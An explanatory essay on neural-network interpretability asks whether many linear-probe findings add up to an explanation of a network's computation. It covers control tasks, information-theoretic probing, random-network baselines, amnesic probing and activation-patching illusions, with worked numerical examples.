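# Do many simple probes add up to an explanation of a neural network's computation?

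## What are probes, features and distributed representations?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers learned from examples, and only slightly from rules that a programmer wrote. Interpretability is the study of how a network gets from its input to its output. Many of its results are short findings about one part of a network. For example, one direction inside a layer signals "plural noun", or one hidden unit becomes active on text about Colorado. Researchers now have a very large number of these findings, but disagree about whether a list of them, however long, explains how the network computes anything.

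### Layers and vectors

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, does arithmetic on it and passes on another list. An activation is the set of numbers that the network computes inside a layer for one input. We can treat it as a vector, meaning a point in a space with one axis for each number. Activations change with the input, while the weights, which determine the arithmetic, stay the same after training.

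Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token, called the residual stream. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two models has 36 layers and a residual stream of 2,880 numbers for each token, and it picks each next token from a vocabulary of 201,088. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) lists 80 layers and 8,192 numbers for Llama 70B.

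Every layer adds to the stream twice, once from an attention block and once from an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward) block. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step for layer k as

hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁) + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

where h′ₖ is the stream after the attention block has added its part. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Attention moves information between tokens. In "The keys to the cabinet", it can bring something about "keys" into the vector for "cabinet". The MLP block then works on each token's vector separately:

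MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Each row of W₁ contains one neuron's weights. The neuron uses them to compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function σ, which in the classic design turns negative values into zero. The layer then multiplies a fixed vector, the neuron's column of W₂, by the resulting value and adds the product to the stream. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

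Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that layers only add to the stream, so at any depth it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. They also note that one MLP block typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. A model the size of Llama 70B has more than two million neurons, which all communicate through a stream of 8,192 numbers.

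If we rotated the whole residual stream and adjusted the surrounding weights to match, the network would behave exactly the same. The stream's individual entries therefore have no special significance, and researchers look for directions, which may run at any angle to the axes. Neurons are different because the function σ acts on each one separately, so rotating them would change the network's behaviour. This is why it makes sense to ask what a single neuron responds to.

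### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to predict some property of the input. It has one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant. Given an activation h, weights w and a constant b, the probe's answer is yes when

w·h + b > 0

and no otherwise. To get w·h, multiply the matching entries of the two vectors and add up the products. A probe whose answer is yes or no is a binary probe.

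Suppose a layer has only three numbers per token, and a probe trained to detect plural nouns has weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and bias b = −1. If the activation for "keys" is (1.2, 0.4, 0.6), the sum is 2.4 − 0.4 + 0.3 − 1 = 1.3, which is positive, so the answer is yes. If the activation for "cabinet" is (0.3, 0.9, 0.8), the sum is 0.6 − 0.9 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.9, which is negative, so the answer is no. Geometrically, the probe divides the space with a plane, and w is perpendicular to that plane, pointing toward the "yes" side. People call this the "plural direction". The same kind of probe on the residual stream of gpt-oss-120b would have 2,880 weights.

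To find w and b, the researcher runs the network on a set of labelled words, saves the activations, and adjusts the probe until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The network's weights do not change. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on words that were not used to train it.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed probes as a general tool and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They fitted probes for object categories to the layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier. A probe on the raw pixels got 99% of the test images wrong, and the error fell almost steadily through the network to 31% at the last block. The error fell because the category became easier to extract with a weighted sum. Deeper layers cannot hold more information about the picture than earlier ones,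 since each layer computes only from what came before.

A probe and a neuron do nearly the same arithmetic. Both take a weighted sum, add a constant and apply something like a threshold. A neuron's weights come from training on the network's own task, and later layers receive its output. A probe's weights come from training it to predict a property chosen by a researcher, and nothing in the network receives its output. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes this as a disconnect between the probe and the original model, which are trained separately. A probe's score also depends on its design and training examples, so even a high score needs careful interpretation.

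### Local and distributed codes

The simplest way for a network to represent a set of items is to give each item its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called this a local representation. They defined a distributed representation as one in which each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many items.

The table shows both codes for four coloured shapes. A 1 means that the unit is on. The local code uses four units, and the distributed code uses three.

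| Item | Local code (units 1, 2, 3, 4) | Distributed code (units A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 |
| Red square | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 |
| Blue circle | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 1 |
| Blue square | 0 0 0 1 | 1 1 1 |

In the local code, an observer can tell whether there is a red circle by looking only at unit 1. In the distributed code, a unit that is on still leaves three possible items. For example, unit A is on for both red items and the blue square, so an observer who sees it on has to check the other units to tell which item is present.

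A linear probe for "red" still works perfectly on both codes. The weights (1, 1, 0, 0) and the constant −0.5 work for the local code, and (1, −1, −1) and 0.5 work for the distributed code. Olah (2023) discusses the local case in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note on coloured shapes like these. Even though the probe works, it would be odd to say that the local code has a "red" feature, because it has one unit for red circles and another for red squares, and the probe adds them together. In either code, every way of sorting the four items into yes and no has a linear probe that fits it, including groupings nobody would think of as a property, such as "red circle or blue square".

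One practical advantage of distributed codes is that what a network learns about one thing can carry over to similar things. Hinton and his colleagues gave the example of a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. Learning this changes the connections from all the units in the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern shares many of those units, so the network also becomes more likely to infer that gorillas like onions. If each animal had its own separate unit, nothing would carry over without some extra mechanism.

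Olah argues that the word "distributed" covers two different strategies. One is composition, which uses a unit for each colour and a unit for each shape, so a red circle switches on two units. The other packs unrelated items into dense patterns like those in the right-hand column. For ten colours and ten shapes, a local code needs 100 units, a compositional code needs 20, and a dense code needs only seven, since seven on-off units have 128 patterns. But dense patterns interfere with each other. If the red circle and the red square in the table both appear, and each switches on its units, the result is 1 1 1, which is the pattern for a blue square. When sixteen coloured shapes are packed into four units, which is the tightest packing possible, a linear probe can no longer pick out most colours or shapes.

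### Features, superposition and interventions

A feature is a property of the input that, according to researchers, a network represents, usually as a direction in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write an activation as a weighted sum,

h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃ + …

where each d is a fixed direction for one feature and each x is the strength of that feature in the current input. A well-known example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen".

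Researchers have not settled on a definition of a feature. Barez and colleagues require a feature to predict a concept and to causally affect behaviour connected with that concept. In the 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah leans towards defining features as the independent units into which a representation breaks down, which does not depend on human concepts. Olah objects to calling every function of the input a feature, because an arbitrary mixture of "car" and "cat" would then count as much as "car" does. A binary probe cannot by itself distinguish such a mixture from a feature, because a researcher can train a probe on any set of labels.

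Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are nearly perpendicular to each other. A space can have only as many exactly perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Features stored this way interfere with each other, because each active feature also produces a weak signal along the directions of others. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When they were rarely active, it began to store extra ones along directions that were not perpendicular. Researchers disagree about how far large language models do the same.

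A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Its training penalises poor reconstruction and the use of too many entries at once. Unlike a probe, it needs no labels. Researchers name an entry after training by looking at the texts that activate it.

An intervention changes an activation on purpose to see how the output changes. One can add a direction, copy part of an activation from another input, or remove something, which is called ablation. To ablate a probe's direction, subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

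h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. In the example with three numbers, the activation for "keys" becomes roughly (0.32, 0.84, 0.38). Its weighted sum w·h is now zero, as it would be for any other word after the same treatment, so this probe can no longer tell plural nouns from the rest. What the network's later layers do with the altered activation is a separate matter, and the reason for doing the experiment.

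### The question

Suppose a researcher has N findings about a network, each of the form "direction i signals property i", where N could be ten or ten million. In the probe formula, the i-th finding means that wᵢ·h + bᵢ is above zero for inputs with property i and below zero for inputs without it, at least on the inputs tested. Do these findings together explain how the network turns its input into its output?

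Whether a researcher's list of directions explains a network's computation depends on which of four things the list should provide. Suppose a language model reads "The keys to the cabinet" and gives "are" a higher score than "is". The researcher's list contains directions for "the subject is plural", "the nearest noun is singular" and "a verb comes next".

At a minimum, a working probe shows that a property can be read from the activation. If the probe for "the subject is plural" is accurate on new sentences, then something in the vector for "cabinet" correlates with whether the subject, several words earlier, is singular or plural.

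Another candidate is information about what the network uses. A layer might encode that the subject is plural without any later layer using that information. If ablating the direction makes the model switch from "are" to "is", that is evidence that the model uses it. If nothing changes, the model might still use it, because the same information may also be encoded elsewhere in the network.

The three findings on the list also don't show how the pieces combine. In the example, the singular "cabinet" might push towards "is" while the plural subject pushes harder towards "are", or attention might skip "cabinet" altogether. The findings fit both accounts. Olah made the same point in a 2022 note with a line of computer code, y = x + 5. To understand it, a reader has to know both what x and y stand for and what the program does with them. To find out what a network does with its variables, researchers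 look for a circuit, which is a set of network parts and the connections between them. A list of directions supplies candidates for the parts but not the connections. Hinton and his co-authors gave a similar warning in 1986. They wrote that people who wire up a network by hand tend to think they understand it, but if its behaviour depends on a whole pattern of interacting influences, "this understanding can often be illusory".

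The last candidate is coverage, meaning how much of the network's behaviour the findings account for. The same model also writes code, translates and does arithmetic. A researcher could test coverage by keeping only the listed directions, discarding the rest of each activation, and counting how many of the model's predictions stay the same.

The answer can differ for each of the four. A researcher might work out exactly how a model chooses between "is" and "are", with interventions to support every step, but explain only a tiny part of what the model does. Another might have a million accurate directions that together touch on nearly every topic, without knowing how any two of them interact.

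## What does a successful probe show?

Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers. Each probe measures how easily a weighted sum of a layer's activations can separate the classes, not how much information the layer contains. As an example of the difference, they noted that a page of computer code can contain more information than a photograph of a lion, but only the photograph would help a person escape the lion in time.

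Comparing probes across layers can reveal faults that don't show up in a network's overall score. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network to recognise handwritten digits and added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed layers.

They also probed a small digit network before training it. A probe on the raw pixels got 8% of the test digits wrong, and the random layers brought the error down to 2%. So a probe can be 98% accurate on a network that has learned nothing. The pixels already make the digits fairly easy to separate, and random nonlinear layers spread the images out further.

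### How many labellings can a linear probe fit?

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many ways of labelling a set of points a linear classifier can reproduce. For N points in d dimensions, the number of yes-or-no labellings that a plane through the origin can separate is

C(N, d) = 2 · Σₖ (N−1 choose k), with k running from 0 to d−1

The formula holds for points in general position, which roughly means that none of them line up by accident. A probe's constant counts as one more dimension, because it acts like a weight on an extra input that always equals 1.

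Four points in a plane, with no three on a line, have 2⁴ = 16 possible labellings. The plane has two dimensions and the constant adds one, so d = 3 and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 labellings that a linear probe can fit. If the points are the corners of a square, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), the two it cannot fit are "exclusive or" (XOR), which is yes when exactly one coordinate is 1, and its negation. XOR's two "yes" corners are diagonally opposite, and no straight line separates them from the other two.

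Adding one dimension makes both labelings linearly separable, since 2 × (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16. For example, adding the product xy as a third coordinate lifts only the corner (1,1) out of the plane. The sum x + y − 2xy is 1 at the XOR corners and 0 at the others, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them.

A residual stream with 4,096 numbers gives d = 4,097 with the constant. A linear probe can then fit any labelling of 4,097 points in general position, including one made by flipping coins. With twice as many points it can fit exactly half of all labellings, and with 9,000 practically none. (Real activations often lie close to a smaller space, which lowers the count.)

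A probe that has fitted labels assigned by coin flips will do no better than chance on new examples labelled by new coin flips, so accuracy on held-out examples is much stronger evidence than accuracy in training. Some layers of Inception v3, an image classifier, produce hundreds of thousands of numbers per image, so Alain and Bengio gave each probe only 1,000 of them, picked at random, to limit overfitting.

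### Control tasks

Held-out sentences can contain words that also appear in the training sentences. If "keys" appears in both, a probe can output the label it learned for that word in training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can perform by memorising labels in this way.

Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, with 45 tags such as "plural noun". In the control task, each word in the vocabulary has a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, so "keys" might always be tagged as a verb. The tags follow no linguistic rule, so a probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

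Hewitt and Liang tested linear probes and nonlinear ones, which are small neural networks with hidden layers. The table gives their results, as percentages, for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

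The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task, but it could learn random tags almost as well as real ones. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", it also often mislabelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe correctly labelled it singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the nonlinear probe picked up separate signs of "plural" and "name" and combined them itself.

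Nonlinear probes do have a use, because simple probes may miss some information about sentence structure. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a nonlinear probe reached 92.3% accuracy and a bilinear one (the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words) reached 89.0%. But the nonlinear probe's selectivity was −0.7, against 6.6 for the bilinear probe, so its higher accuracy may come partly from its greater capacity to memorise.

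Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes tagged slightly less accurately on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, and barely more accurately than on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors (96.3%). By accuracy alone, the second layer seems to add almost nothing, but its selectivity was the highest of the three, at 31.4 against 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to probes on the second layer relying less on recognising individual words. They compared probes to craftspeople because a probe's results depend on its own ability to learn as well as on the representation it is given.

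A good control tests for the specific shortcut a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will recover an answer when a researcher copies them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the average margin was 0.284 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

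Control tasks also have problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the separate classifier with a prompt to the language model itself. This method reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. A probe's accuracy on random tags can also depend on the activations. If they make each word easy to identify, they already supply most of the information needed to match words to random tags.

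### Information and ease of extraction

Barez and colleagues interpret high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction behind this. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, which is how much an activation R reduces uncertainty about a property T:

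I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's average prediction error, measured in bits, cannot be lower than H(T | R). Subtracting that error from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information, apart from sampling error, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. Pimentel and colleagues also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since learning words is part of knowing a language.

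Their argument has an awkward consequence for probing as a whole. Activations cannot contain more information about grammar than the sentence S they come from, and they are very unlikely to contain less. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same vectors, so someone with unlimited computing power could work back from the vectors to the sentence. For the language model BERT this gives

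I(T; S) = I(T; BERT(S))

A perfect probe would thus reveal something about language and nothing about BERT.

Pimentel and colleagues then trained powerful probes in eleven languages to compare BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. BERT was ahead in only five languages for parts of speech, and in all eleven for grammatical relations, by at most 12%. Some of the differences for parts of speech were negative, such as −4.2% for Turkish. If BERT's vectors determine the word, as the theory assumes, the true difference cannot be negative. With limited training data, the probes had missed information in BERT's vectors. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should work on defining ease of extraction.

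*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores a probe by the number of bits in the shortest message that would let one person send the labels to another when both already have the activations. The message can be short if a simple rule connects the activations to the labels, because the sender only has to describe the rule and correct its few errors. If there is no pattern, the sender has to list nearly every label. The score therefore covers both the quality of the predictions and the effort needed to reach it.

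Another approach limits who is doing the extracting. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with an opponent's plans but are no help to someone who cannot decrypt them. The theory fixes a family V of permitted predictors and defines usable information as

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where the two terms are the lowest average errors, in bits, that any predictor in V can achieve without X and with X. If V contains every possible function, this becomes ordinary mutual information, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes.

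The square shows how far the two measures can diverge. If all four corners are equally likely, the coordinates contain one bit of information about XOR. But a linear probe with probabilistic outputs can do no better than give every corner a 50% chance. Its error is one bit with or without the coordinates, so the usable information is zero. Adding the product xy as a third coordinate raises the usable information to one bit.

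The result depends on V, the set of predictors the probe may use. Linear predictors are a reasonable choice for a residual stream, since each neuron that reads the stream first computes a weighted sum of it. But several layers can compute nonlinear functions. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation may encode a property in a highly nonlinear form, so that total information about the property is high but usable information is low. A failed linear probe therefore does not show that the property is missing.

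### Probes for arbitrary combinations

Linear probes can also succeed on properties that a model has no obvious reason to compute. In an experiment on LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta, a researcher took 3,000 true and false statements about the locations of cities, half of them containing the word "not". The researcher put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and "Bob:" in front of the others, then trained a probe to detect whether a statement contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not" (the XOR of the two properties).

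The probes took as input the 5,120 numbers in the residual stream at layer 14, and were trained on 2,400 statements, 80% of the total. Cover's theorem suggests that a probe with this many inputs could fit almost any labelling of so few examples, so success in training would mean little. But accuracy on the remaining statements was perfect or nearly perfect. It was similarly high with random text that ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed".

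As a control, the researcher shuffled the model's weights, which destroys what it has learned but keeps the overall spread of values. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", because the same word always enters the network as the same vector. The XOR probe scored no higher than 75%, which a probe can reach by answering yes whenever either property is present. The XOR direction therefore seems to depend on something the model learned in training.

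Other researchers questioned what the XOR probes had found. One suggested that the model never computes XOR as such. If it represents "Alice" slightly differently when "not" is present, a probe in thousands of dimensions can use that small, systematic difference to read XOR. Another pointed out that combining properties with "not" could be useful for predicting text. A third passed artificial inputs through random networks and found that XOR became readable only if the inputs repeated the same properties many times. Some control probes had also scored below 50%, worse than chance, because a random split of a small, balanced set makes the training and test statements slightly dependent on each other. An early attempt to repeat the result with product reviews and a different model reached at most 75% accuracy on XOR.

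If models contain many such combinations, probes become less reliable in new situations. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for "true statement" only on sentences without "not". On those sentences, "true" and "true XOR contains not" have identical labels, so the probe may learn a mixture of both directions. On sentences with "not", the two labels are opposite, so the XOR part of the mixture works against the "true" part. Probes often generalise better than this predicts. One likely reason is that the XOR directions are weaker. In LLaMA-2-13B, "not" and "Alice" lay along the first and third strongest directions of variation in the data, while their XOR appeared only from about the sixth.

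Neuroscientists call a similar finding mixed selectivity. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* credits the term to Mattia Rigotti and colleagues, who reported in 2013 that many neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys performing a memory task responded to combinations of conditions. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains why the type of combination matters. A neuron that adds two signals leaves the four possible conditions in the same plane, but one that combines them nonlinearly can lift a condition out of the plane, as the product xy does for the square. The number of distinctions a linear readout can make grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

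Simple random wiring can produce mixed selectivity. In the model network of *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, 99.9% of the units had it. But *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity seen in PFC* (Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2014) compared random models with recordings from monkeys, and the models only partly explained the data. A linear readout of some combination shows that the population of neurons keeps that combination distinguishable, but it is weak evidence that the brain, or a language model, has a separate variable for it.

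### Findings in untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists reported scanning a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted social emotions. An analysis that tests thousands of small regions will find some that match by chance unless it corrects for the number of tests. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same weakness. Several of its methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, can give plausible findings on networks with random weights.

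Their remedy is a statistical test. A researcher applies the same method to the real network and to B randomised copies, then computes

p = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

A small p means random networks rarely do as well. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21 (about 0.048), and with 100 copies it is about 0.01.

Méloux and colleagues tried this on BERT with 100 randomised copies. In the first test, linear probes predicted whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. The gap did widen in later layers, so the result does not show that training made no difference. In the second test, on parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks.

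The other layers may still contain much information about parts of speech, because much of it is already in the vectors for individual words and survives a pass through random layers. Comparing a probe with random guessing doesn't distinguish this information from whatever the layers have computed. Comparing it with a probe on a randomised network of the same design helps to separate the two.

The choice of which weights to randomise determines what the comparison isolates. Méloux and colleagues kept the trained word vectors of a small language model, Pythia-160m, and randomised only the layers above them. They then used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After the random layers, this fell to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random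 ones. Most of the "map" that a probe finds could therefore come from the word vectors. The model learns these vectors in training, but its layers do not have to compute the part of the map that the vectors already contain.

*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the network are equivalent controls for choosing a probe, provided that the control is random. They still address different doubts about a finding, because random labels show how much a probe can memorise and random networks show how much it can read without any learned computation.

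Méloux and colleagues also ask researchers to report how uncertain a finding is and whether the claim is descriptive or causal. Their deeper worry is that the same evidence often fits several incompatible explanations. In their example, a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A probe on either unit would read the input perfectly. Forcing just one unit to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other unit still produces the right answer. To see that both units matter, a researcher has to set each one to 1 in turn while the input is 0, which changes the output.

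## Does the network use what a probe finds?

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to catalogue many properties that they could read from networks' activations, as Barez and colleagues describe in their history of the field. This work did not show which of these properties the networks relied on.

### Properties that a task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on a task in which one grammatical property was useless, and then probed for that property. The task was to read two sentences and decide whether the first makes the second true, makes it false, or does neither. From a standard collection of 392,702 sentence pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help a model choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equally large sample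 with mixed tenses.

Probes detected tense almost equally well after either kind of training. For one recurrent network, their accuracy was 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training, where chance was 50%. Much of this accuracy came from the word vectors, which had already been trained on general text. When the models started from random word vectors instead, the probes scored only a little above 60%, again with almost no difference between the two kinds of training.

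The researchers sorted the sentences automatically, and their tense labels matched the standard ones only about 89% of the time, so the data probably included some sentences in other tenses. A second experiment avoided this problem. The models compared two strings of the letters "a" and "b" and decided whether they began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings, where it was irrelevant to the answer. Probes still detected the "c" well above chance, although less well in networks with fewer hidden units.

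These experiments show that a network can encode a property its task does not require. Testing whether a particular network uses a property requires an intervention.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned the probe into a tool for removing information. They applied it to BERT, a language model that fills in words, as follows:

1. Run BERT on text and save the last layer's activation for each word.
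2. Train a linear classifier to predict a property of the word, such as its part of speech.
3. Remove the directions that the classifier relies on, with the same kind of projection as for the "plural direction" earlier. A property with 12 possible labels has up to 12 directions.
4. Train a new classifier on what remains and remove its directions too. Repeat until a new classifier does no more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
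5. Pass the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and count how often it still picks the right word.

The repetition matters because a property can be readable along many directions, and removing the first one leaves the others in place.

Deleting almost anything from an activation might do some damage, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In the main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and its predictions were right about 94% of the time before any removal. All figures in the table except the number of directions are percentages.

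| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 labels) | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 labels) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
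| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could detect phrase boundaries well, but removing that information from the network did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from removal, though a correlation is hard to detect with only six properties.

The result for phrase boundaries applies only to the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the target word and removed information about phrase boundaries from middle layers instead, accuracy fell somewhat. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and still encode them in the last layer without using them there.

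Removal also affected some words much more than others. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech labels cut BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but its accuracy on hidden nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In one case BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and". This makes sense if predicting small grammatical words depends mainly on part of speech, while predicting nouns depends more on the topic.

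The top row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Removing 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's activations leaves little information of any kind, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. They found that random removal did more damage than targeted removal for grammatical relations and for the 45 part-of-speech labels.

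They then tried gentler methods. One of these, mean projection, removes one direction per label, from the average activation of all other words to the average for words with that label. It made the property about as hard to read with a linear probe as the original method did. For grammatical relations, it removed 41 directions instead of 779. Word accuracy fell to 79.5% for grammatical relations, 65.4% for the 45 part-of-speech labels and 86.9% for the 12 labels. Removing the same number of random directions left it at about 94%. So BERT seems to use these properties, but most of the original collapse in accuracy came from losing other information.

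Even a precise removal takes out only what a linear classifier can detect. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers still came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. The later layers had apparently rebuilt it from information that the linear classifiers had missed. A removal that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use a property.

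### Removing selective units

A related experiment removes whole units. Linear probes often put the most weight on units that respond strongly to one class and weakly to others, which suggests that these selective units are the important ones. In 2022, *Much Easier Said Than Done* tested this by ablating highly selective units in four image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101). Accuracy fell only slightly, and sometimes not at all.

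Selectivity combined with a unit's average activity predicted the damage better than selectivity alone. This may be because a unit can separate two classes perfectly while producing values too small to affect the next layer much. A probe can compensate by giving that unit a large weight, but the network's own weights are fixed. The study still found some overlap between the units that probes pick out and those that matter, which may be why probes are often useful.

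### An edit that opens a new pathway

Instead of removing information, researchers can copy it from one run of the network into another, which is called activation patching. If copying an activation from a sentence about "keys" into one about "key" changes the output from "is" to "are", the copied part seems to carry grammatical number. To patch along a single direction v of length one, replace the target's component along v with the source's:

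h_target + (v·h_source − v·h_target) v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) showed that patching activations along a direction v can change the output in the expected way even when the network does not normally use v.

Suppose one component of a network produces two numbers, (p, q). The first, p, is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second, q, makes the output "are" more likely when it is positive, but it is always 0 on ordinary text. Other components determine the network's verbs.

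The plural source then has the activation (1, 0) and the singular target has (−1, 0). Let v be the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The source's component along v is 1/√2 and the target's is −1/√2, so the patch adds √2 times v, which is (1, 1). The target's activation becomes (0, 1), so q is 1 and the network switches to "are".

The diagonal patch works by using the information in p to switch on q, which normally stays at 0. This makes v look like the network's plural direction. But copying p alone has no effect because the network doesn't use p, and copying q alone has no effect because q is 0 in both runs. Copying the entire activation has no effect either. Makelov and colleagues call the p direction disconnected and the q direction dormant.

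Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier research had found that middle attention blocks signal which of the two name positions holds the repeated name, and that later attention blocks use this signal to pick the other name. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction v that carries this signal by training it so that patching along it would change the answer as much as possible.

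They did this once in the residual stream and once among the neurons of an MLP block that, according to the earlier research, plays little part in the task. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A value of 100% means the preference disappeared on average, and a negative value means it grew.

| Location | Learned direction | Without its disconnected part | Whole activation |
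|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons, layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The residual stream direction passes every check. The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and copying all the neurons at once has no useful effect, as in the two-number example. When an MLP block has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, at least three quarters of the dimensions in the neurons' activation space are disconnected, meaning they cannot affect the block's output.

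Makelov and colleagues also fitted a direction to an MLP block with random weights and added the resulting change to the real block's output. This patch worked even better than the one using the direction from the trained block. A random block has learned nothing about names, so a successful patch cannot show that a block has learned about them.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed the word "illusion". In their view, such directions are facts about how a network represents things, and a good method should find them. They also argued that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because it can reject an obviously correct direction. Geiger is also an author of the final version of the paper that the reply criticises.

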